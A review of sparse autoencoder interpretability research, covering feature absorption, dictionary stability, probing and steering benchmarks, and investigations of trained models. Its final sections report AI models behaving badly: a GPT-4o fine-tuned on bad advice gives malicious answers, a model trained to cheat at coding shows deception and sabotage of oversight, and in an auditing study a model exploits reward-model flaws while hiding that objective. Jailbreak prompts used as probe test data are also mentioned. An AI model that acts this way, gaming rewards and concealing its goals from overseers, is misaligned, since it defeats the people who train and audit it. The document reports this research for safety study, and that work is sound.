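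The SAE could also give the "short" latent the decoder direction s + t and change the encoder of the "starts with S" latent so that it doesn't activate on "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, and the L1 penalty falls to 1 (or to 1.41 if decoder directions must have length 1). TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption lets them use one of their k active latents for something else. Chanin and colleagues proved that under an L1 penalty, more absorption always lowers the loss in this setting. They also saw a weaker form of absorption in artificial data when the specific feature occurred with the general one only 95% of the time.

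In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 looked like a clean detector of words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe trained to detect words starting with S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does when active, so it contributed roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction.

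The researchers then asked the model for the first letter of "short". Ablating latent 1085 hurt the correct answer far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating it had almost no effect. The model was evidently getting the letter S from latent 1085, the "short" latent.

To measure how common absorption is, they looked for words whose first letter a probe could identify while all the latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a case as absorption only if one other latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and clearly had the largest effect on the answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope it was more common at 65,000 latents than at 16,000, and more common at low L0. The count is conservative because it leaves out cases where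 several latents absorb the letter together or the main latent is only weakly active. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention heads have moved the letter to the token where the model answers.

First letters are unusually easy to test for because a spelling rule gives the right answer in every case. A latent for deception is harder to check this way, but the same pressure toward absorption applies. If the SAE also has a latent for some common kind of deception, the general deception latent may not activate on that kind. Matryoshka training reduces absorption but doesn't eliminate it.

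### Stitching dictionaries together

A wider SAE could be splitting a smaller SAE's latents or capturing new information. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, distinguished these cases by moving latents between SAEs, which they call stitching. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and two SAEs from Gemma Scope.

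The researchers took one latent at a time from a wider SAE and added it to a narrower one. In GPT-2, latents with no close match in the narrower SAE (a similarity below 0.7) tended to reduce its reconstruction error, so the narrower SAE must have been missing what they represent. Latents with a close match tended to increase the error, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice. Removing the matching latents from the narrower SAE at the same time could fix this. By adding the new latents and swapping the overlapping ones, the researchers turned a 768-latent SAE step by step into a 12,288-latent one, and the error fell on average at each stage.

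So narrow dictionaries are incomplete, as expected. More surprisingly, some latents in the wider SAE resembled several latents in the narrower one. These may be compounds, like the single latent for French legal text in the earlier worked example. If the inputs are shapes that vary in colour and form, with three options for each, a narrow SAE can represent each shape with two of six latents, such as "blue" and "square", while a wider one can use one of nine compounds, such as "blue square".

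To look for latents that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE represents each direction as a sum of a few "meta-latents", about four on average. It split a latent for Einstein into scientist, Germany and famous person, among others. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of narrower SAEs. They concluded that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a unique and complete list of indivisible units, and advised trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task.

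The Einstein example shows that a latent with a clear name and consistent examples may be divisible. It doesn't show that the language model lacks a unit for Einstein. Even if the model had a separate direction for Einstein, a meta-SAE could approximate it as the sum of nearby directions for related concepts.

### The case for atoms

In October 2026, three researchers at Cornell argued that the instability has been misread. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. They postulate that there is a fixed list of M directions, the atoms, and that every representation is exactly a sum of at most K of them with strengths that are never negative. The atoms may overlap, but not so much that two different sums give the same vector. Formally, if the columns of A are the atoms, there is some γ above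 zero such that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of numbers v with at most 2K nonzero entries. If two different sums of K atoms were equal, their difference would be a nonzero v with Av = 0, which this rules out.

Their first theorem is that the atoms are the only efficient description. It holds if any K atoms can occur together in freely varying proportions and any competing dictionary also satisfies the limit on overlap. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can describe every representation exactly with fewer than K terms each. A dictionary with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K terms for some inputs, and one with the same M and K would be the same dictionary in a different order. The theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that use K or more terms.

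Real SAEs are too small to list every atom, and their reconstructions aren't exact. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. If pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain atom i, an SAE with m latents recovers the atom whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the sum of these shares over all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the SAE's size. As the SAE grows, T(m) shrinks and the list of recovered atoms gets longer, starting with the most common.

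The conditions are demanding. The SAE must use the right K, and its error must be within a constant factor of the best possible. Every input must contain exactly K atoms, with strengths that vary smoothly, and the presence of one atom must never guarantee the presence of another. A third theorem relaxes the last condition for families with one general atom and two specific ones. It guarantees that the latents are active on the right inputs, but not that they have the right directions, because part of a direction can be moved between a specific latent and the general one without increasing the error.

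The theorems have computer-checked proofs, but real models may not meet their conditions. Training also doesn't always reach a low enough error for the theorems to apply. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, three of the four SAE designs missed nearly all the planted features even with the correct width and L0.

### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on 90 million texts.

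The researchers predicted that many latents in a small SAE would reappear in every larger one. In the two models tested, 73% and 69% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match at every larger width. When the researchers matched latents by when they were active instead of by direction, the figures were 60% and 66%. These rates are impressive because each latent had to match in five comparisons, but the roughly 3,000 latents that matched by direction are only about 2% of the largest dictionary. The theory also did not specify how many matches to expect. If atom frequencies are inversely proportional to the square of their rank, the theorem guarantees a number that grows with the square root of the width, which is far fewer than the experiment found.

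The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different text would share latents. Pairs of SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15% and usually about 1%. Some of the datasets contained the same texts, which may partly explain the higher percentages for SAEs.

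The last and boldest prediction was that a general latent that splits as the SAE grows should eventually reappear. A small SAE might have one latent for pets. A larger one might have a latent for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", but none for all pets. A still larger one could have separate latents for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Peng and colleagues call mixed latents such as "pet and dog" molecules.

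They found this pattern with texts starting with "a". In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to at least 88% of the examples for every two-letter beginning shown. With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" responded to only 24% of the texts starting with "ab" and 34% of those starting with "ap". With 131,072, it responded to 95% and 93%. However, the dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones. Too low an L0 may therefore cause most of the splitting, which is consistent with Chanin and colleagues finding more absorption at low L0.

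All these tests used two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector, mainly to help search engines find texts with similar meanings. A chat model's residual stream has a vector for every token, and it also carries position, grammar, predictions of the next token and massive activations. A tidy sum of topics is therefore more plausible in an embedding than in the middle of a chat model. Peng and colleagues call residual streams a natural next test.

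### Where the two sides conflict

The opposing results are surprisingly compatible. Stitching showed that wider SAEs add information that narrower ones lack, as the recovery principle implies. Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, and a dictionary has the least room for rare atoms. Although the stable shares in the table above fall as SAEs get wider, the number of stable latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B grows from about 9,200 in the narrower SAEs to about 31,600 in the wider ones.

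Leask and colleagues and Peng and colleagues disagree about whether large or small SAEs contain the compound latents. Leask and colleagues break latents from large SAEs into parts that resemble latents from small ones, while Peng and colleagues break latents from small SAEs into latents from larger ones. In one of Peng and colleagues' SAEs with 4,096 latents, a single latent responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and they rewrote it as a sum of latents from their largest SAE. Scaling up takes researchers further from the model's units if wider SAEs contain more compounds, and closer if they contain fewer.

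The answer depends on whether activations meet the theory's conditions. The coloured shapes don't, because no object is both blue and red, and "blue" and "square" always have the same strengths. Nine compound features, such as "blue square", can therefore reproduce the shapes perfectly. If the strengths varied independently, a single "blue square" direction could not reproduce every blue square. Features packed into a plane break the limit on overlap, since any three directions in a plane can be weighted to cancel out. If the unstable latents in GPT-2 come from regions where features are packed this way, the postulate is false there, and no dictionary, however wide, would give a unique answer.

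A decisive experiment would train SAEs on one middle layer of a chat model, at widths from 16,000 to several million. Each width would need several values of L0, several seeds and at least two separate sets of text, plus a copy of the model with random weights as a control. If the atomic theory is right, then at a suitable L0, latents that are stable in the narrow SAEs should reappear in all the wider ones, absorption should eventually fall, and there should be less and less for a meta-SAE to take apart. If the number of compound latents instead keeps growing with width at every L0 that still gives a sparse dictionary, Leask and colleagues are right about the residual stream.

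So far, absorption on the residual stream has mostly got worse with width, both in Gemma Scope and in SAEBench, but those comparisons stopped at about 65,000 latents. Gemma Scope has SAEs with a million latents for a few layers, so anyone could extend the absorption test to that width. Comparing seeds would require new SAEs, because all of Gemma Scope's used the same seed.

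## Evidence from tasks: probing and steering against simpler methods

Performance on practical tasks is an indirect test of whether an SAE's dictionary matches the language model's features. If it does, the SAE's latents should help people with tasks such as recognising harmful requests or making a model write about a chosen subject. But a few dozen labelled examples are enough to train a probe or compute a steering direction, with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train an SAE, so success at a task is weak evidence unless these simpler methods do worse.

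An SAE can fail such a test because its dictionary has no latent that matches the concept, or because the researcher picked the wrong latent. A better selection method can fix the second problem without new training.

### Probing on 113 datasets

It was reasonable to expect SAEs to help with probing, especially when training data are scarce or unreliable. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a probe trained on 20 examples can separate the classes perfectly in countless ways, most of which rely on coincidences in those texts. If a few latents represent the concept, a probe that uses only those latents has fewer ways to fit such coincidences.

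*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained on raw activations, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The questions included whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. The researchers ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, took the layer 20 activation at the last token, and encoded it with an SAE from Gemma Scope. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. The probes on raw activations were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

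The score was AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who trains every available probe, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. They chose probes on validation data because trying more probes gives more chances of a lucky test score. This method doesn't work if the validation data are misleading, so for wrong labels and unfamiliar text they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

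| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Nothing (up to 1,024 balanced examples) | Slightly worse on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain at any level |
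| Distribution shift | Test texts changed in language or style, on eight datasets | Often worse |

The practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets under ordinary conditions and for as many as 40 under the harder ones, so SAE probes had many chances to improve the results.

One of the failures under distribution shift has a clear cause. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a latent described as "mentions of living rooms". This latent alone had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same texts in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The description was accurate for English text but did not mention that the latent depended on the language.

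Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, so they could pick up evidence from any token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes went from beating the last-token baselines on 2.2% of datasets to beating them on 19.6%. But this gave the SAE probes the whole text and the baselines only one token. Taking the highest value of each coordinate of the activation doesn't fix this, since a single coordinate has no particular meaning. The researchers instead trained a probe that learns where to look:

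score = Σₜ wₜ (v · xₜ), with wₜ = softmax(q · xₜ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v is the direction the probe reads. Once the baselines included this probe, the SAE probes won on only 8.7% of datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, with promising SAE results disappearing as the team found stronger baselines.

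Across eight SAE designs trained on Gemma 2 2B, newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

The results are strong evidence against using SAEs for routine classification, but weaker evidence that the latents don't match the model's true features. Logistic regression on the activation is already very good, so even a dictionary of the true features might give probes only a mild advantage, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge.

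### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues studied one concept, harmful intent, and made the test data unlike the training data. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They disguised some harmful requests with four jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks and two new innocent requests, including one to repeat the text in capitals.

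The linear probe on the activation had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Single latents did much worse and generally couldn't fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. The team had predicted the opposite, because they expected a probe with a few meaningful inputs to ignore superficial cues that a probe on the whole activation would learn.

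To find out whether the SAE had lost the relevant information, they trained linear probes on its reconstructions. These probes can use everything the SAE preserves, so their accuracy doesn't depend on which latents are chosen. On familiar data, the probes scored only about 0.002 below probes on the original activations. On the unfamiliar set, the gap was 0.048 for the original Gemma Scope SAE and 0.039 for one fine-tuned on chat data. So the SAE kept enough information to distinguish the familiar prompts but lost some of what the linear probe used on unfamiliar ones.

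Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it. Their SAEs may also have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them imperfectly. Or the dictionary may represent misleading cues just as well as real ones, so that training a probe on it doesn't favor the real ones. They guessed that several of these were true. The reconstruction test supports the explanation that the SAEs missed something, but it doesn't rule out the others.

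### Steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for both steering and detection. It uses two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept is the Neuronpedia description of a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE, so every concept has a designated SAE latent.

The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept. Half were responses that GPT-4o mini had written to include the concept, and half were ordinary responses from the model under test. The simplest of these methods, difference in means, computes

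w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

and steers by adding a multiple of w to the model's activations. For an SAE, the researchers added a multiple of the latent's decoder direction instead. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and they put it before the user's request.

Each method then had to bring the concept into answers to ordinary requests. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (c), whether it was relevant to the request (i), and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

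score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the score 0, so a model gets no credit for talking about the Golden Gate Bridge if it ignores the request. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five requests and tested the best strength on five other requests.

These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
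|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one learned direction per concept | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer. Difference in means beat the SAE on both tests, though only modestly at steering, where it did better on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains a direction to both detect and produce a concept. It steered more than three times as well as the SAE. The data for one concept cost less than a cent.

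Steering by adding a direction worked badly for most methods, including SAEs. The linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that detects a concept well may still be poor for steering.

Prompting may not be a fair competitor, since chat models are trained to follow instructions. A prompt is the better choice for someone who just wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. But prompting doesn't test whether a direction is meaningful, so the comparison with difference in means is more relevant to that question.

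### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

In AxBench, labelled examples made the SAE a much better detector but did not improve steering. Those examples showed only which text activated a latent. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) instead chose latents by their effect on the output.

For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens its decoder direction most promotes. They then ran the model on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") with the latent raised to a high value, and found whichever of the 20 tokens now ranked highest. If that token has probability p and rank r among the V tokens in the model's vocabulary, the latent's output score is about

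(1 − r/V) × p

minus the same quantity without steering, which is usually close to zero. A high score means that the latent really does make the model produce the tokens its direction points to. The test takes a single run of the model and no labelled data.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B was active on the word "primary" and its direction also promoted "primary", but its output score was almost zero. Raising the latent's activation moderately had no obvious effect, and raising it further made the model repeat "school". A latent for "hair" in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and raising its activation made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. In general, latents with high output scores were in the last third of the model. Latents in the first half mostly reflected the input, and few latents both reflected the input and had high output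 scores.

Arad and colleagues then ran AxBench's steering test on the 9B model and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Steering score, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means (Wu and colleagues) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
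| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over the scores in the first row. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The rest of the improvement was already present in the unfiltered rerun, perhaps because Arad and colleagues used different requests and a different judge model. They didn't rerun the other methods under these conditions, so we can't conclude from the table that a filtered SAE beats ReFT-r1 in layer 31.

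The filter also removes concepts from the SAE's average. Even a threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of latents in a separate random sample. If the latent for a concept fails the filter, the SAE has no way to steer towards that concept, but this no longer lowers its score. The other methods' averages include every concept. The remaining concepts may also be easier to steer towards, because the filter favours latents that promote particular words, like "hair". The result shows that some latents steer well and that a test that takes little compute can find them, but not that an SAE can steer towards most of the concepts a user might name.

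### Better labels for the latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that Neuronpedia's descriptions were part of the problem. They labelled latents with the tags that users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and physics. For each latent and tag, they measured the share of each post's tokens that activated the latent, and how well that share predicted the tag. They left out tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches in each forum.

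The paper's full title includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, average SAE steering scores on several forums were around 0.6, about the same as Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA and well above the reported scores for difference in means. Prompting was still better. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun LoRA or difference in means on their own concepts. They also couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with SAEs from Llama Scope.

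As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia descriptions. These latents scored about as low as in AxBench, so the improvement can't come just from a more generous judge or better-tuned steering strengths. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues also tuned the strength for each concept.

Easier concepts are a more likely partial explanation. A tag such as "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a Neuronpedia description such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations", and prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But easier concepts can't be the whole explanation, because SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept.

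Most of the remaining gap was in the quality of the answers. When the researchers raised a latent for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The concept rating was 2 but the relevance rating was 0, so the overall score was 0. With a latent for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. That answer scored 1.5. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it for products.

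They also found that leaving out the output score, which was central to Arad and colleagues' method, made only a modest difference. The latents chosen with the tags steered better than random latents even when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, so choosing latents with real labelled text evidently helped beyond giving them clearer names.

### Steering with groups of latents

A well-chosen latent may also steer weakly because of feature splitting, which can leave it covering only part of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, August 2026) proposes a way to recover the other parts.

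Liu and colleagues start from four existing methods that steer with many latents at once, often a hundred or more. These methods compare latents on examples of wanted and unwanted output, rank them by how much they differ, and keep the top ones. They keep fewer of the top latents and fill the remaining places with the nearest neighbours of those they kept, measured by the similarity of their decoder directions. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.6 gets 60% of its usual strength.

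They tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B with three tasks: changing the sentiment of a text, making it less toxic, and controlling what the model does when its memory conflicts with the prompt. Adding neighbours improved the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and method. The median gain was only 1.2 percentage points, and some gains weren't statistically significant. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%, for reducing toxicity with Llama 2. Splitting therefore seems to hide some useful latents, but finding them has a small effect.

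Even before neighbours were added, the SAE methods beat difference in means, a simpler steering method, in 20 of the 24 combinations. This reverses the ranking in AxBench, which limited each concept to a single latent. However, the main comparison doesn't include prompting, and both language models were old by August 2026.

Steering with many latents is also closer to difference in means than it looks. Suppose a method gives each latent a weight equal to the difference between its average values on wanted and unwanted outputs:

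v = Σⱼ (average wanted zⱼ − average unwanted zⱼ) dⱼ

Because the decoder only adds up directions, adding up the contributions of all the latents gives the difference in means computed from reconstructions. Keeping only some of the latents removes parts of that vector, so the SAE filters a direction that comes from labelled examples. The filter's success doesn't depend on any single latent having a clear meaning.

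### Was it the dictionary or the choice of latent?

In AxBench, the SAE was worse at detecting concepts mostly because of how its latents were chosen. The latent whose description matched the concept had an average AUC of 0.695, compared with 0.942 for difference in means. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the SAE's score to 0.917, which closes 90% of the gap without changing the dictionary. Wu and colleagues point out that the descriptions tend to name tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

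However, the concepts in AxBench came from the dictionary itself, so it was likely to have a latent for each of them. Kantamneni and colleagues used datasets whose concepts came from elsewhere. They already chose latents with labelled data and used up to 128 at a time, and the SAE probes still did worse than simpler methods. A better search might find a few better latents, but the dictionary is a more plausible cause of those results. The evidence that the dictionary is at fault is direct for harmful requests, because probes on the reconstructions did worse without anyone choosing latents. The "living room" latent is also a fault in the dictionary, because it was an excellent choice for English text and nothing in the labels showed that it would fail in French.

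The causes of the steering failure are harder to separate. Arad and colleagues' filter shows that some of it came from choosing latents that have little effect on the output. But if every latent for a concept has a low output score, no method of choosing will help. The scores may be low because of the layer, since a latent early in the model can affect the output only through many later steps. Feature splitting makes the causes even harder to separate, because the dictionary has all the pieces of a concept but they are hard to find. Some of the failure also has nothing to do with SAEs. The linear probe and difference in means steered poorly too, probably because adding any fixed direction at every token is a crude way to change a model's answer.

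### The case for discovering unknown concepts

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue that these experiments tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. They note that probing and steering start with a concept the researcher has already named, so labels and prompts are available, and that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about the concept than the original activation. An SAE should be more useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept, for example when asking what makes people click on a headline.

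The concept can be a familiar one. A researcher who knows what surprise is may not know beforehand that it predicts clicks. There are far too many possible concepts to test one by one, but an SAE reduces them to a list of a few thousand that a computer can search.

Their main example is a 2025 study by Movva and others. The team trained an SAE on text embeddings, picked the latents that best predicted an outcome such as the number of clicks, and used a language model's descriptions of those latents as hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and human raters found them more helpful. Other researchers have used SAEs to find differences between two versions of a model, or which properties of an answer human raters prefer. One study of rater preferences found that raters in a training dataset often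 preferred toxic answers.

Latents that are too faulty for classification can also still be useful for discovery. A latent for protests that is active on only half of the headlines about protests would be a poor detector, but it could still suggest that protests affect clicks. The researcher can then label the headlines for protests and test the idea without the SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues see this as a major reason why SAEs can succeed at discovery with imperfect latents.

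The argument accounts for the main results above. AxBench, the 113 datasets and the test on harmful requests all began with a known concept, so they provide little evidence about whether SAEs are good at finding unknown ones. The replies on steering also begin with known concepts, so they are only weak evidence for or against the argument.

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs in two cases to look for unknown problems in their data. In one, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent was active on many ungrammatical sentences labeled "grammatical". A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels, and on those sentences the latent was more accurate than logistic regression. But checking where logistic regression disagreed with the labels also exposed many of the errors.

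The other dataset contained text by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. The researchers then ran their ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation.

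These are real discoveries, and neither needed an SAE. But in both cases the researchers first noticed the problem using an SAE, and showed that a simpler method could find it only once they knew what to look for. An SAE also helped Smith and colleagues find a problem in their data. One of the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They fixed this before training their final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. They weren't sure they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, though they thought other methods could probably have found it. An SAE makes such problems easier to notice because it gives a list of separate candidates that already have descriptions, while a linear probe mixes all the cues into one direction.

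The defence is also weaker for discoveries about a language model than for discoveries about text. Researchers can check a hypothesis about headlines by labelling headlines, and the result doesn't depend on whether the latent was accurate. But labelling text isn't enough to show what the model represents. Someone who found the "living room" latent while browsing might conclude that it was the model's general concept of a living room, and more English examples would only seem to confirm this. Searching the latents also can't reveal what the SAE has left out, such as the information about harmful intent.

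The evidence for discovery is also indirect, because the study of headlines used an SAE on text embeddings rather than on a language model's residual stream. Its comparison with prompting is from 2025, and language models have since become much better at proposing hypotheses. A current test would give a strong model the same dataset with and without an SAE, and count how many hypotheses from each setup hold up on new data.

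## Evidence from investigations of trained models

The headline study in the previous section used an SAE to learn about text. A more ambitious aim is to learn something new about a language model, such as why it misbehaves or whether it recognises that it is being tested. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published a few such investigations of their own models.

### Why bad car advice made GPT-4o malicious

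In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using about 6,000 examples each time. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

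The team, at OpenAI, wanted to know what had changed inside the model. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its original training data. They then ran the model on the same 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and calculated for each latent

Δⱼ = (average zⱼ after fine-tuning) − (average zⱼ before fine-tuning)

They averaged these differences over nine misaligned models, ranked the latents, and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases.

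The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features to find out which ones affected behaviour. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction made them behave better.

The latent with the strongest effect was tenth in the ranking. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it was active on role-play jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Many of the other nine related to sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice. One of the ten was 573rd in the ranking, so steering with just the top few dozen would have missed it.

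These latents suggested that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character, including nasty ones, from its original training text. On this explanation, fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened the characters who would give such answers, along with their other habits. Some evidence for this doesn't depend on the SAE. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

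### What the SAE added

A method that takes less compute can find a direction that controls the same misaligned behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that Soligo and others applied difference in means to misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models behave better.

The SAE gave Wang and colleagues several directions with readable examples, whereas difference in means gives one unlabelled vector. This let them see that models trained on different data activated different latents. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a latent for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, though this comparison used only one training run per dataset. Wang and colleagues also say that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did.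 Their account is useful, but it isn't based on a controlled comparison.

The toxic persona latent may also work as an early warning. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the latent was already clearly more active, although the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on the main test, but the latent was more active than in a model trained without cheating, and the cheating model showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

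An early-warning system also needs a low rate of false alarms. The latent perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the main comparison, but that comparison covered a small set of models with similar training. A vector from Soligo and others' method might do as well if monitored in the same way. Repairing the model also didn't require an SAE, since fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the misalignment.

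Wang and colleagues describe their case as fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that reliably produced it, and could detect it with an automatic grader. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the cause was likely to be among the biggest changes. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. Someone reading 100 descriptions might well have noticed them, but checking which latents caused the problem still required a test that produced the misbehaviour.

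### The auditing game

An auditing game removes one of these advantages, because the investigators don't know what is wrong with the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained.

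Three of the teams found the objective. According to Wang and colleagues, some teams used SAEs to identify the problem and trace it to the training data. This is better evidence of discovery than the persona study, because the teams didn't know the objective beforehand and their answers could be checked against the correct one.

It is harder to say how much the SAE contributed. The three successful teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The fourth team's failure suggests that some of this extra access helped, but not which part. Searching the training data takes little effort, and a team that had the data without an SAE might have succeeded too, but the game included no such team as a control. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result.

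### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 know it was being tested?

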